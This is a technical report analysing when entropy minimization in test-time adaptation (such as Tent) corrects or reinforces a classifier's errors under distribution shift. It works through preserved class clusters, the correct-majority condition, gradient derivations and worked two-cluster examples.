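# When Entropy Minimization Corrects Errors Under Distribution Shift: The Role of Preserved Class Clusters

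## Adapting a classifier to shifted data without labels

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and it usually learns to do this from labeled examples. Its accuracy tends to drop, often a lot, under distribution shift, when new inputs come from a different distribution than those examples. The source is the data the model learned from, and the target is the shifted, unlabeled data it must now classify.

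An image classifier trained on clean photographs can make many more errors on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 is a standard image-recognition network, usually trained on ImageNet, which holds about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, report that the network's error on clean test photographs is 23.9%. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured an error of 60.8% across a standard set of synthetic corruptions that includes sensor noise. A grainy photograph of a spaniel still shows a spaniel, so this is an example of covariate shift, which Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, define as a change in the distribution of inputs,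 p(x), while the probability of a label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same.

Labels for a few thousand noisy photographs would be enough to retrain the model. Without labels, one option is domain adaptation, which trains on labeled source data and unlabeled target data together, but privacy rules or the size of the data often make it impossible to have both at once. Test-time adaptation instead starts from a trained model and updates it on the unlabeled target inputs as they arrive. The most common approach is entropy minimization, which changes the parameters so that the model's predictions on the target inputs become more confident. This can either correct the model's errors or reinforce them.

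### Features, logits and entropy

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) write a classifier as two functions in sequence, h(φ(x)). The function φ turns the image x into features, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer (2,048 of them in ResNet-50). The head h is that last layer, a linear function that gives one score, or logit, per class: zₖ = wₖ·φ(x) + bₖ. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

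The decision boundary is the set of features at which the two highest logits are equal. Because the head is linear, the boundary between classes i and j lies on a flat surface, and the gap zᵢ − zⱼ grows in proportion to the distance from that surface. Features far from every boundary therefore give confident predictions, and features near a boundary give two top logits that are almost equal.

Prediction entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. It is the Shannon entropy of the class probabilities:

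H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose there are only three classes: dog, cat and fox. A clean photograph of a dog produces logits of 5.0, 1.5 and 0.4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.039 + 0.105 + 0.046, or about 0.19. A noisy version of the photograph produces logits of 1.0, 0.87 and 0.53, which become probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy is then about 1.08, just below the maximum for three classes (log 3, about 1.10).

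If the first two probabilities in the confident prediction are swapped, so that the model gives "cat" 0.96, the entropy is still 0.19 because the formula contains no label. A model can therefore reach low entropy by being confidently right or confidently wrong, and there are many more ways of being wrong. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method that also filters which images it learns from, five times on heavily blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. They adapted on one image at a time, which is unstable, so the spread is probably wider than usual. Still, if entropy minimization reliably corrects errors in some settings, this must depend partly on where the model starts and how the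 target data are arranged, not just on the objective.

### From semi-supervised learning to test time

The original proposal, *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004), already relied on how the data are arranged. It trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones from the same distribution, maximizing the likelihood of the labels minus λ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled examples, where λ weights the unlabeled examples. Predictions are uncertain near the boundary, so the entropy term favors a boundary where there are few points. Grandvalet and Bengio were explicit that this is an assumption about the data that may not hold, since unlabeled examples carry less information the more the classes overlap.

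Their simulations support this. With two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in 50 dimensions, the entropy term reduced average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier given every label. The gain was modest, and the unlabeled examples helped mostly when the clouds barely overlapped.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, moved entropy minimization to test time and dropped the labels. Their method, also named Tent, has entropy as its only loss. They chose this loss because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and stronger corruption raised both entropy and error.

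### What Tent does with one batch

Tent adapts a classifier through its normalization layers, of which a network like ResNet-50 has dozens. For each channel, a normalization layer standardizes the intermediate signal x with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, and then rescales and shifts the result to γx̂ + β. The layer computes μ and σ from data, while the scale γ and the shift β are parameters learned in training.

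Before adaptation begins, Tent discards the source values of μ and σ and designates γ and β as the only parameters that it will optimize. They make up less than 1% of the model. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used for ImageNet, it then proceeds as follows:

1. A batch of 64 noisy photographs enters the network. Each normalization layer computes μ and σ from the batch itself and standardizes with those.
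2. The head produces 64 predictions. These are the answers for this batch.
3. Tent averages the entropy of the 64 predictions.
4. A backward pass computes how that average would change with every γ and β, and Tent moves each of them a small step downhill: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β, with a step size η of 0.00025.
5. The next batch passes through the altered network. The update comes too late for the batch that produced it, unless someone runs that batch again.

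All other parameters stay fixed, including those of the head, so the decision boundary stays where it is in feature space and adaptation moves the features instead. Grandvalet and Bengio moved the boundary while keeping the data fixed. Because all images share the same γ and β, Tent cannot move one image across the boundary without affecting the others. Wang and colleagues rely on this sharing because the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by assigning all probability to the class that is already most likely.

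The choice of which parameters to update also matters in practice. In the reported experiments, updating the whole network with the entropy gradient never did better than the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but performance degraded with further optimization.

### The corruption benchmarks, and what each step contributes

Most of the evidence on entropy minimization comes from benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by corrupting ordinary test images. They used 15 corruption types in four groups:

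- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which makes 75 versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to 10,000 small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C does it to small images in a hundred classes.

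Adaptation papers often report results only at severity 5, the highest level, and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in doing so. *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for steering image representations, excludes severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is hidden, the label can't be recovered from the image, so it is no longer useful to treat the shift as a pure covariate shift.

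Step 1 of Tent's procedure also works on its own. This is called normalization recalibration, and it recomputes μ and σ on target data without taking a gradient step. Noise changes the mean and spread of the signals inside the network, so the source statistics no longer center them, and all the later layers receive inputs on a different scale than in training. Schneider and colleagues corrected only these statistics. They raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% by computing the statistics from all 50,000 images with a given corruption. With batches of eight images, they reached 48.6% by blending in the source statistics to steady the estimate. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reported that the same correction works. Recalibration does not use predictions, so these gains do not depend on confidence or the decision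 boundary.

The table shows the two contributions separately. The error rates are from Wang and colleagues, except for the unadapted error on ImageNet-C, which is from Schneider and colleagues' run of the same architecture.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | Recalibration only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
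| ImageNet-C, all severities | 60.8% | 49.9% | 44.0% |

On CIFAR-10-C, recalibration accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which error falls, and the entropy step for the other 3.0. Most of Tent's improvement over the unadapted model therefore should not be credited to entropy minimization. The entropy step still removes about 17% of the errors that remain after recalibration on CIFAR-10-C, and about 12% on each of the other two benchmarks.

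Tent also seems to have a different kind of effect from recalibration. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy CIFAR-100 images after each method. Recalibration moved them closer to the features of the clean images. Tent moved them further from the clean features, but closer to those of a model adapted with the true labels. The comparison covered only one corruption on one dataset, so it is suggestive at best.

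The effect of entropy minimization is easier to isolate in networks that have no batch statistics to recalibrate. The layers described so far perform batch normalization, which computes its statistics across many images. Group and layer normalization do not depend on the batch. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found entropy minimization more stable on networks that use these layers, but under severe shift the networks still often collapsed, assigning every image to a single class.

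### The two conditions

Wang and colleagues' own results with Tent were uneven. When a classifier trained on photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) was adapted to handwritten digits (MNIST), Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 8.2% after ten passes over the data. In the opposite direction, Tent raised error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, a new set of natural photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure.

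Tent can improve a model's accuracy even when all the predictions it starts from are wrong. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Entropy Enigma*, using ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They removed every image that the model initially classified correctly, 45% of the set, ran Tent on the rest, and measured accuracy on separate held-out images. Accuracy rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when no images were removed. This is hard to explain if Tent works by reinforcing confident predictions that are already correct, and it suggests looking at how the images are grouped in feature space.

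The account under examination does exactly that, and it sets two conditions.

The cluster condition is that the target features still form one class cluster per class after the shift. A class cluster is a dense region of feature space that holds mostly one true class and is separated from other clusters by a low-density region.

The boundary condition is that the classifier's errors lie near its decision boundary. Only the edge of a cluster is then misclassified, and the rest forms a "correct majority" on the right side of the boundary. If the class clusters are also preserved, an update that makes the majority more confident can move the misclassified edge to the correct side, because all the images share the same γ and β.

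Press and colleagues' experiment is also hard to reconcile with the boundary condition. In a further test, they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, leaving only errors in which the true class was not a close contender. Tent still gained 7.88 points on the held-out images. The held-out images may have included errors near the boundary, which adaptation could have corrected through the shared parameters. But the result rules out a simple version of the account, in which the model must already correctly classify most of the images Tent adapts on.

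The two conditions are independent. Suppose noise shifts the features of all dog photographs by the same amount, deep into the region that the head assigns to cats. The dogs remain as tightly packed as before, with a clear gap around them, so a new head trained with labels could separate them perfectly. But the existing head confidently classifies them all as cats. The cluster condition holds but the boundary condition fails, so lowering entropy further only packs the dogs more tightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Nielen and colleagues describe partial versions of this, in which a shift pushes some clusters partway across the boundary before adaptation begins.

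Grandvalet and Bengio built a case in which errors can lie near the classifier's boundary even though the classes don't form clusters. They kept their two Gaussian clouds but drew the true class border through the middle of both, so that each cloud contained both classes equally. A classifier whose boundary is slightly displaced from that border errs only in the thin strip between the two, so all its errors are close to its boundary. But the points are dense there, and the empty region between the clouds doesn't separate the classes. A rival method that modeled the clouds directly got steadily worse as they gave it more unlabeled data. Their entropy method was unharmed because cross-validation on the labeled examples set λ close to zero, effectively turning off the entropy term. Tent can't make this adjustment because it has no labeled examples.

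## How lowering entropy moves a prediction

Gradient descent changes each parameter in the direction that lowers the entropy, so its effect on a prediction depends on how entropy varies with the logits. This is easiest to work out with two classes, where the prediction and its entropy depend only on z, the first logit minus the second. The model predicts the first class when z is positive and the second when z is negative, so the decision boundary is at z = 0.

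### The push on one prediction

The probability of the first class is the sigmoid of z, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). By the chain rule, its slope is the product of two factors:

- dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p) = −z
- dp/dz = p(1 − p)

This gives dH/dz = −z p(1 − p), so a gradient descent step of size η taken directly on z adds η z p(1 − p) to it. The "push" on the prediction is z p(1 − p). Because p(1 − p) is always positive, the push has the same sign as z and moves the prediction further from the boundary, whichever side it is on.

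| z | Probability of the predicted class | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.073 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.003 |

The push is largest where z tanh(z/2) = 1, at |z| ≈ 1.54. It is smaller near the boundary because the factor z is small, and smaller far from the boundary because p(1 − p) shrinks roughly exponentially. Very close to the boundary, the push is about z/4, so a prediction's own push lowers its entropy by an amount proportional to z². *Confidence Falls Short* (2026), a paper on classifiers that combine several kinds of input, derives the same result for any number of classes, showing that the effect of entropy minimization is second-order small near a uniform prediction.

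### More than two classes

The multi-class slope follows from the derivative of the softmax, ∂pⱼ/∂zₖ = pⱼ(1[j = k] − pₖ), where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. The appendix of *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) substitutes this into the entropy:

∂H/∂zₖ = −pₖ(log pₖ + 1) + pₖ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) = −pₖ(log pₖ + H)

The push on logit k is pₖ(log pₖ + H), which is positive when pₖ exceeds e^(−H). *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) points out that this threshold is the inverse of the effective number of classes, and several classes can be above it at once.

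For example, the noisy dog photograph from earlier has probabilities of 0.40 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for fox. The entropy is 1.08, so the threshold is 0.34. The pushes are +0.066 on dog, +0.011 on cat and −0.076 on fox. Cat gains more slowly than dog, so the gap between them widens.

The leading class always receives the largest upward push, because p(log p + H) is negative below the threshold and increases with p above it, and the highest probability is never below the threshold. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) also proves that entropy descent raises the largest probability, but it assumes that all the others fall. The conclusion holds even when that assumption fails. For example, if the probabilities were 0.40 for dog, 0.39 for cat and 0.21 for fox, descent on the logits would raise both dog and cat.

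### Why an error cannot correct itself

If descent could change only the logits of a single input, the input's predicted class would never change, because the leading logit would grow at least as fast as any other, whatever the step size. Sukumar and Thayasiyam checked this numerically and found that the top class never changed in 3,000 steps. They credit the original result to Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024), in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*.

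Real methods change the logits indirectly, by changing the parameters θ. With two classes and one input, this can't reverse the direction in which z moves. A small step on θ changes z by η‖∇z‖² z p(1 − p), where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to θ, and the extra factor ‖∇z‖² can't be negative. With more classes, the same parameters affect several logits at once. The vector of logits changes by −ηJJᵀ∇H, where J holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter and ∇H is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits. The matrix JJᵀ mixes the pushes on different logits, so a logit with a positive push can fall. In CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short text descriptions, Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that the actual change in a logit had the same sign as its push only 61.5% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The guarantee is therefore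 exact for free logits, but with several classes it is only a guide to what a network will do.

Even so, updating a model on one image at a time seems to achieve little in practice. The methods that Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied make 64 cropped and flipped copies of an image, keep the copies with the most confident predictions, average those predictions, and in some versions take one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average. They then reset the model before the next image. On a set of difficult natural photographs, choosing the copies raised accuracy by 18.94 percentage points, while the gradient step lowered it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no update. For a related method that adapts network parameters, the gradient step did not improve the averaged prediction in any of the 54 configurations that Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried.

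### How one input moves another

Corrections therefore have to come mostly from other inputs, through parameters that they share. Suppose a method like Tent lowers the average entropy of N inputs x₁, …, x_N. One small step changes the parameters by (η/N) Σᵢ zᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ∇z(xᵢ). The logit of any input x then changes by approximately

Δz(x) ≈ (η/N) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) zᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = ∇z(x) · ∇z(xᵢ)

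Each input contributes a push, multiplied by a coupling k that measures how similarly the parameters affect that input and the one whose prediction is moving. If raising one γ raises the logits of two noisy dog photographs together, that γ adds to their coupling, and if it raises one photograph's logits and lowers the other's, it subtracts. When the coupling is negative, a push from one input moves the other in the opposite direction.

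*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced the DeYO method, works this out for a linear classifier that updates its own weights. The coupling is then the dot product of the two feature vectors. The paper calls an input harmful if adapting on it reduces the gap between the mean logits of the two true classes. This happens when

ŷ v(x) · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

where ŷ is the predicted class (+1 or −1), v(x) is the feature vector, and m₊ and m₋ are the mean target features of the two classes. Another way to read the condition is that the model's prediction disagrees with that of a linear classifier pointing from one true class mean to the other. Confidence does not enter into it, so a very confident input can be harmful. The true label of x doesn't enter either, so an input can be misclassified and still help to separate the classes.

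This may explain part of the puzzling result from Press and colleagues, in which Tent gained accuracy even after they removed every image that the model initially classified correctly. With many classes, the gain could also arise because lowering entropy on one misclassified image helps with another. For example, lowering entropy on a dog photograph that the model calls a cat, with dog in second place, can raise both the cat and dog logits relative to fox. That can help the model classify a similar photograph for which dog and fox have nearly equal probabilities. This mechanism is a weaker explanation for their stricter test, which removed all images whose true class was in the top ten, because a class ranked that low is less likely to be above the threshold.

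The couplings also help explain which inputs matter most. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) found that low-entropy inputs contributed more to adaptation than high-entropy ones, and that inputs with very high entropy could reduce accuracy. The weak push near the boundary explains the first finding but not the second, since a weak push should do little harm. However, a weak push can still move the parameters a lot if the input's logits are very sensitive to them. Niu and colleagues linked collapse to noisy images that produce large parameter gradients.

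The formula holds only for small steps, because the couplings change as the parameters move. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured JJᵀ in CLIP before and after a single large update, and it changed by 1.75 times its original size.

### Ten members of one cluster

The simplest form of coupling is an offset to each class's logit that is the same for every image. If adaptation moves all images' features by the same vector δ, a fixed linear head changes the logit for class k by wₖ · δ in each image, so all the couplings are equal. Tent's β parameters can approximate this shift.

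Take ten photographs of the same true class, in one cluster, where positive z is correct. Nine are at +1.5 and one is wrongly at −0.3. On its own, the misclassified photograph would move to −0.37 after one step of size 1. With a shared offset, the calculation is different:

1. Each of the nine has a push of +0.224, and the error has a push of −0.073. The mean is (9 × 0.224 − 0.073)/10, or about 0.19.
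2. After one step, the nine are at +1.69 and the error is at −0.11.
3. The mean push is now about 0.20. After the second step, the nine are at +1.89 and the error is at +0.09, on the correct side.

Average entropy fell from 0.50 to 0.42, but the entropy of the corrected photograph rose slightly. To change class, its prediction had to cross z = 0, where entropy is highest. The average still fell because the predictions for the other nine photographs became more confident.

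If we reverse all the signs, nine photographs are classified wrongly at −1.5 and one is classified correctly at +0.3. The entropies and the steps stay the same, because entropy does not depend on which label is right. After two steps, the photograph that was classified correctly is at −0.09, so it is now wrong too and accuracy has fallen from 10% to zero.

### Lowering entropy without changing any prediction

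Entropy also falls when every logit is multiplied by the same factor s > 1. This makes the probabilities more extreme but keeps the logits in the same order, so no prediction changes. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to s at s = 1 is −z²p(1 − p), which is never positive. Scaling therefore lowers the entropy of both correct and incorrect predictions. An offset, however, has to raise the entropy of some predictions to lower that of others.

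Scaling can also hinder correction. If the ten photographs share a scale as well as an offset, and each step updates both, the misclassified one takes four steps to cross the boundary instead of two. Changing the scale moves it away from the boundary while changing the offset moves it closer. The other nine also become confident sooner, so they move the offset less.

Networks do seem to use this route. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on snow-corrupted ImageNet photographs at severity 5, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. The size of the logits grew rapidly, the predictions increasingly favored one class, and the model collapsed. *COME* (2024) also reports that predictions become overconfident after Tent, with extremely high probability on one class. Falling entropy during adaptation is therefore weak evidence that a model is correcting its errors.

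### From nearby errors to a correct majority

The boundary condition requires the classifier's errors to lie near its decision boundary. This condition needs refining, as the ten-photograph example shows when we change the starting logits and let only the offset move.

| Starting logits (positive is correct) | Initial mean push | Result with steps of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at +1.5, one at −0.3 | +0.19 | The error crosses after 2 steps |
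| Nine at +1.5, one at −4 | +0.19 | The error crosses after about 90 steps |
| Nine at +1.5, one at −5 | +0.20 | The error stalls at about −0.9 |
| One at +1.5, nine at −0.3 | −0.04 | The correct one becomes wrong after 13 steps |
| Three at +1.5, seven at −0.3 | +0.02 | All seven errors cross after 10 steps |
| Nine at +8, one at −1.5 | −0.02 | The error moves away, to about −3.3 |

Distance from the boundary does matter. An error at −5 never crosses, because by the time it gets close, the other nine predictions are so confident that their combined push only balances the error's own. But in the fourth row, all the errors are very near the boundary, and adaptation still makes things worse because most of the cluster is on the wrong side.

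This leads to the correct-majority condition, which is that most members of a class cluster already lie on the correct side of the boundary. The condition only counts members, so it is an approximation. In the last two rows, three fairly confident correct photographs outweigh seven uncertain errors, and a single error at −1.5 outweighs nine almost certain correct photographs. More precisely, a misclassified input x crosses the boundary if the sum Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) zᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) keeps pointing toward its true class until x reaches the boundary. The count is a good substitute for this sum when the members of a cluster are similarly coupled and the correct ones are neither close to the boundary nor almost certain.

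*Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) replaces entropy with a different loss because entropy's gradient vanishes for confident predictions. The new loss is the negative log of the ratio of the leading class's probability to the sum of all the others. With two classes this is −|z|, so every input has a push of size 1 whatever its confidence, and the mean push in this example depends only on how many inputs are on each side. Nine correct photographs and one error always give a mean push of 0.8, so the error at −1.5 crosses after two steps even when the nine are at +8. If most of the predictions were wrong, the same loss would move the correct ones to the wrong side just as reliably. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that Tent assumes confident target predictions are usually correct. The replacement loss depends at least as much on the majority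 being right.

The sum also runs over the whole batch, including images of other classes. If two clusters lie on opposite sides of the boundary, their pushes on a shared offset partly cancel. For a correct majority of dogs to recover a misclassified dog, that dog should be coupled more strongly to the other dogs than to the cats, which is why the cluster condition matters. When a linear classifier updates its own weights, the coupling depends directly on the features, so photographs that are close together in feature space affect the others in nearly the same way. For Tent, whose parameters are spread over many earlier layers, the same effect is a plausible assumption. *CAMA* (2026) describes the opposite extreme in vision-language models, where features can become so compressed that all inputs receive the same prediction. Every optimum of entropy minimization then assigns all probability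 to a single class.

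## A worked example with two clusters and a displaced boundary

The ten photographs in the previous section all belonged to one class, so they couldn't show the effect of a gap between two classes. This section shows that effect with two continuous clusters and one movable boundary. The calculation is original to this report, although two papers analyze closely related problems.

Let each feature be a single number x. The target data are split evenly between a lower class and an upper class, whose features follow Gaussian distributions centered at d − m and d + m, both with standard deviation s. Before the shift, the centers were at −m and +m, so the source classifier has its boundary at b = 0, halfway between them. The shift moved both clusters by d but left the boundary at 0.

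The logit is z = k(x − b), with positive values predicting the upper class. The constant k sets how quickly confidence grows with distance from the boundary b. It is different from the coupling k(x, xᵢ) used earlier. Adaptation changes only b. Tent instead keeps the boundary fixed and moves the features, but shifting every feature left has the same effect on the logits as shifting the boundary right.

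### Why descent moves the boundary toward low density

Write h(z) for the entropy of a two-class prediction with logit z, and f(x) for the density of the target features. The expected entropy with the boundary at b is

J(b) = ∫ f(x) h(k(x − b)) dx

The function h is symmetric, peaking at log 2 when z = 0 and falling toward zero on both sides. J(b) is therefore a constant times a weighted average of the target density around b, with weights shaped like h. Expected entropy is higher when the boundary lies in a denser region, so gradient descent on b moves the boundary in the direction that lowers this smoothed density. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, use the same technique, writing the expected loss of a linear classifier as a smoothed loss averaged over the data.

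The width of the bump determines how much detail the smoothing removes. Its variance follows from the slope of the entropy, −z p(1 − p), and integration by parts:

1. The area under h is ∫ z² p(1 − p) dz. Since p(1 − p) is the density of the standard logistic distribution, this is the variance of that distribution, π²/3.
2. The integral of z² h(z) is ⅓ ∫ z⁴ p(1 − p) dz, or 7π⁴/45.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives a variance of 7π²/15, about 4.6. Measured in x instead of z, this is 4.6/k².

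Now replace the bump with a Gaussian of the same variance. Smoothing one Gaussian with another adds their variances, so the smoothed density consists of two equal Gaussians with variance s² + 4.6/k² and centers 2m apart. Such a mixture has two peaks with a valley between them only if half the distance between the centers exceeds the standard deviation. The condition for a valley is therefore

m² > s² + 4.6/k²

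If the condition holds, a boundary that starts between the two peaks moves to the valley at x = d, which is also the most accurate position. A boundary that starts outside the peaks moves away from both clusters until the classifier assigns everything to one class. If the condition fails, there is a single peak at x = d, and descent moves the boundary away from the most accurate position, whichever side it starts on.

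The Gaussian replacement is accurate enough for the cases below. With m = 2 and k = 4, the formula gives 1.93 as the largest s that still leaves a valley, and numerical integration of the exact entropy agrees to two decimal places. The formula is too strict for tight clusters. At s = 0.5 and k = 4, it requires m > 0.73, but the exact entropy already has a valley at m = 0.68. If each cluster shrinks to a single point, the formula requires km > 2.15, but km > 1.54 is enough, where 1.54 is the logit at which a single prediction's entropy changes fastest.

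### Three shifts

All three cases use m = 2 and k = 4. The table gives the result of gradient descent on b with small steps.

| Shift d | Spread s | Lower class correct at start | Upper class correct at start | Valley? | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | >99.9% | Yes (4 > 0.54) | 7.9% | 0.003% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 16% | >99.9% | Yes (4 > 0.54) | 42% | 50% |
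| 1.5 | 2.5 | 58% | 92% | No (4 < 6.5) | 25% | 50% |

With d = 1.5 and s = 0.5, the clusters are centered at −0.5 and 3.5, so the old boundary at 0 misclassifies the rightmost 16% of the lower cluster, or 7.9% of all the data. The density falls to the right of 0, so descent moves the boundary right until it reaches the valley at 1.5. Expected entropy falls from 0.178 to 0.012. Both conditions hold here, because the clusters are intact, the errors lie an average of 0.26 from the old boundary, and most of each class starts on the correct side.

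With **d = 2.5 and s = 0.5**, the clusters are as tight and as far apart as before, and a new head trained with labels would still classify 99.997% of the data correctly. But their centers are now at 0.5 and 4.5, so most of the lower class is on the wrong side of the old boundary. Density falls to the left of the boundary, so descent moves it left, away from all the data. Error rises to 50% because the classifier predicts the upper class for every input.

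These errors are also fairly close to the boundary, at an average distance of 0.64 when the cluster centers are 4 apart, so the majority determines the outcome, as it did with the ten photographs. The starting entropy is 0.178 for both shifts, because they put the lower cluster's center 0.5 from the boundary on opposite sides, and binary entropy is symmetric, as Shamsi and colleagues state in a lemma. The entropy gradient has the same size for both shifts but the opposite sign.

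**d = 1.5, s = 2.5.** The centers are back at −0.5 and 3.5, but the clusters overlap heavily. The best boundary, at 1.5, would be 79% accurate. The initial boundary classifies most of each class correctly and is 75% accurate overall, yet entropy minimization raises the error to 50%. The overlapping clusters form a single density peak at 1.5, so the most accurate boundary has the highest expected entropy (0.095, compared with 0.088 at the start). Raising k would not help. A larger k narrows the bump, but even with no smoothing, a valley would require m² > s², and here m² is 4 and s² is 6.25.

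Entropy falls in all three cases, so a drop in entropy alone doesn't show that adaptation succeeded. Collapse always gives lower entropy than a boundary in the valley. The good solution for d = 1.5 and s = 0.5 is therefore only a local minimum, and descent reaches it because of the starting position.

### An optimal classifier that adaptation destroys

A published example provides an outside check on the case with no valley. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) draw two equal classes from Gaussians centered at −1 and +1 with variance 1, and start from the best possible classifier. Here m = s = 1. Since m² doesn't exceed even s² alone, no value of k produces a valley.

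They first adapted this classifier on data with no shift. The boundary was already in the best position, where it classifies about 84% of each class correctly, but entropy minimization still moved it outward until the classifier always predicted the lower class. The boundary had started exactly at the peak of the smoothed density, where the slope is zero. Their batches had 64 samples, so random differences between batches would be enough to move it off the peak. When they shifted both classes by +1, the classifier collapsed again.

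Bar and colleagues propose matching the distribution of entropies on the target data to that on the source data, instead of minimizing entropy. In their example, this left the unshifted boundary close to its original position and effectively restored the accuracy lost to the shift. Their method requires a sample of source entropies, which Tent doesn't need.

### How sharp the dividing line is

With tight clusters, the peaks of the smoothed density are almost exactly at the cluster centers. A boundary starting at 0 is therefore on the side of the lower peak that leads to repair when d < 2, which is also when most of the lower class is classified correctly. So in this simple setting, the correct-majority condition is practically the same as the condition that separates repair from collapse.

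A small difference in shift around this line reverses the outcome. At s = 0.5, descent reduces the error from 21% to 0.003% for a shift of 1.9, but raises it from 29% to 50% for a shift of 2.1. A large shift can therefore be less dangerous if it happens in small steps, because a boundary that settles in the valley after each step never has to cross a peak.

Having a bare majority of a class on the correct side of the boundary is sufficient for correction only if the clusters are well separated. As the clusters widen, a majority predicts the outcome less reliably, even before the valley between them disappears. At s = 1.5, the clusters overlap enough that each peak is about 1.77 from the midpoint instead of 2. With d = 1.9, a valley exists and 53% of the lower class is on the correct side, but the boundary starts just outside the lower peak, and descent moves it away from the data.

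Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point in a small neural network. They colored handwritten digits so that color matched the digit's class with a set probability in the source data but was unrelated to it in the target data. When that probability was 0.95, the network relied partly on color, and entropy minimization raised its target accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the probability was 0.97, entropy minimization lowered target accuracy from 72% to 67%. The experiment supports the general claim that the same procedure can help or hurt depending on how good the initial predictions are, which Chen and colleagues also build into their theorems as an assumption. It doesn't test the formula, because the shift isn't a translation of two clusters.

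### Subtracting the batch mean

When the whole dataset is displaced, a simpler remedy is to subtract the mean of the target features before applying the old classifier. This is a simplified model of normalization recalibration, which adjusts both the mean and the spread in many layers.

If the two classes are equally common, the mean of the target features is exactly d. Subtracting it puts the clusters back at −m and +m, so the old boundary is in the right place again. Error falls to 0.003% for both shifts with s = 0.5, including the one that entropy minimization made worse. With s = 2.5 it falls from 25% to 21%, the lowest error any single boundary can achieve. Mean subtraction doesn't use predictions, so it doesn't require a correct majority or a valley.

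However, it does need balanced classes. If a fraction q of the target data belongs to the upper class, the mean is d + m(2q − 1). Subtracting this is equivalent to placing the boundary at that point in the shifted data, too close to the more common class. For m = 2 and s = 0.5:

| Share of upper class | Boundary relative to the midpoint | Error after mean subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.003% |
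| 75% | +1.0 | 1.7% |
| 90% | +1.6 | 19% |
| 99% | +1.96 | 46% |

With 90% of the data in the upper class and d = 1.5, the unadapted classifier would have an error of only 1.6%, since the old boundary cuts into the rare class. Mean subtraction makes this error about twelve times larger.

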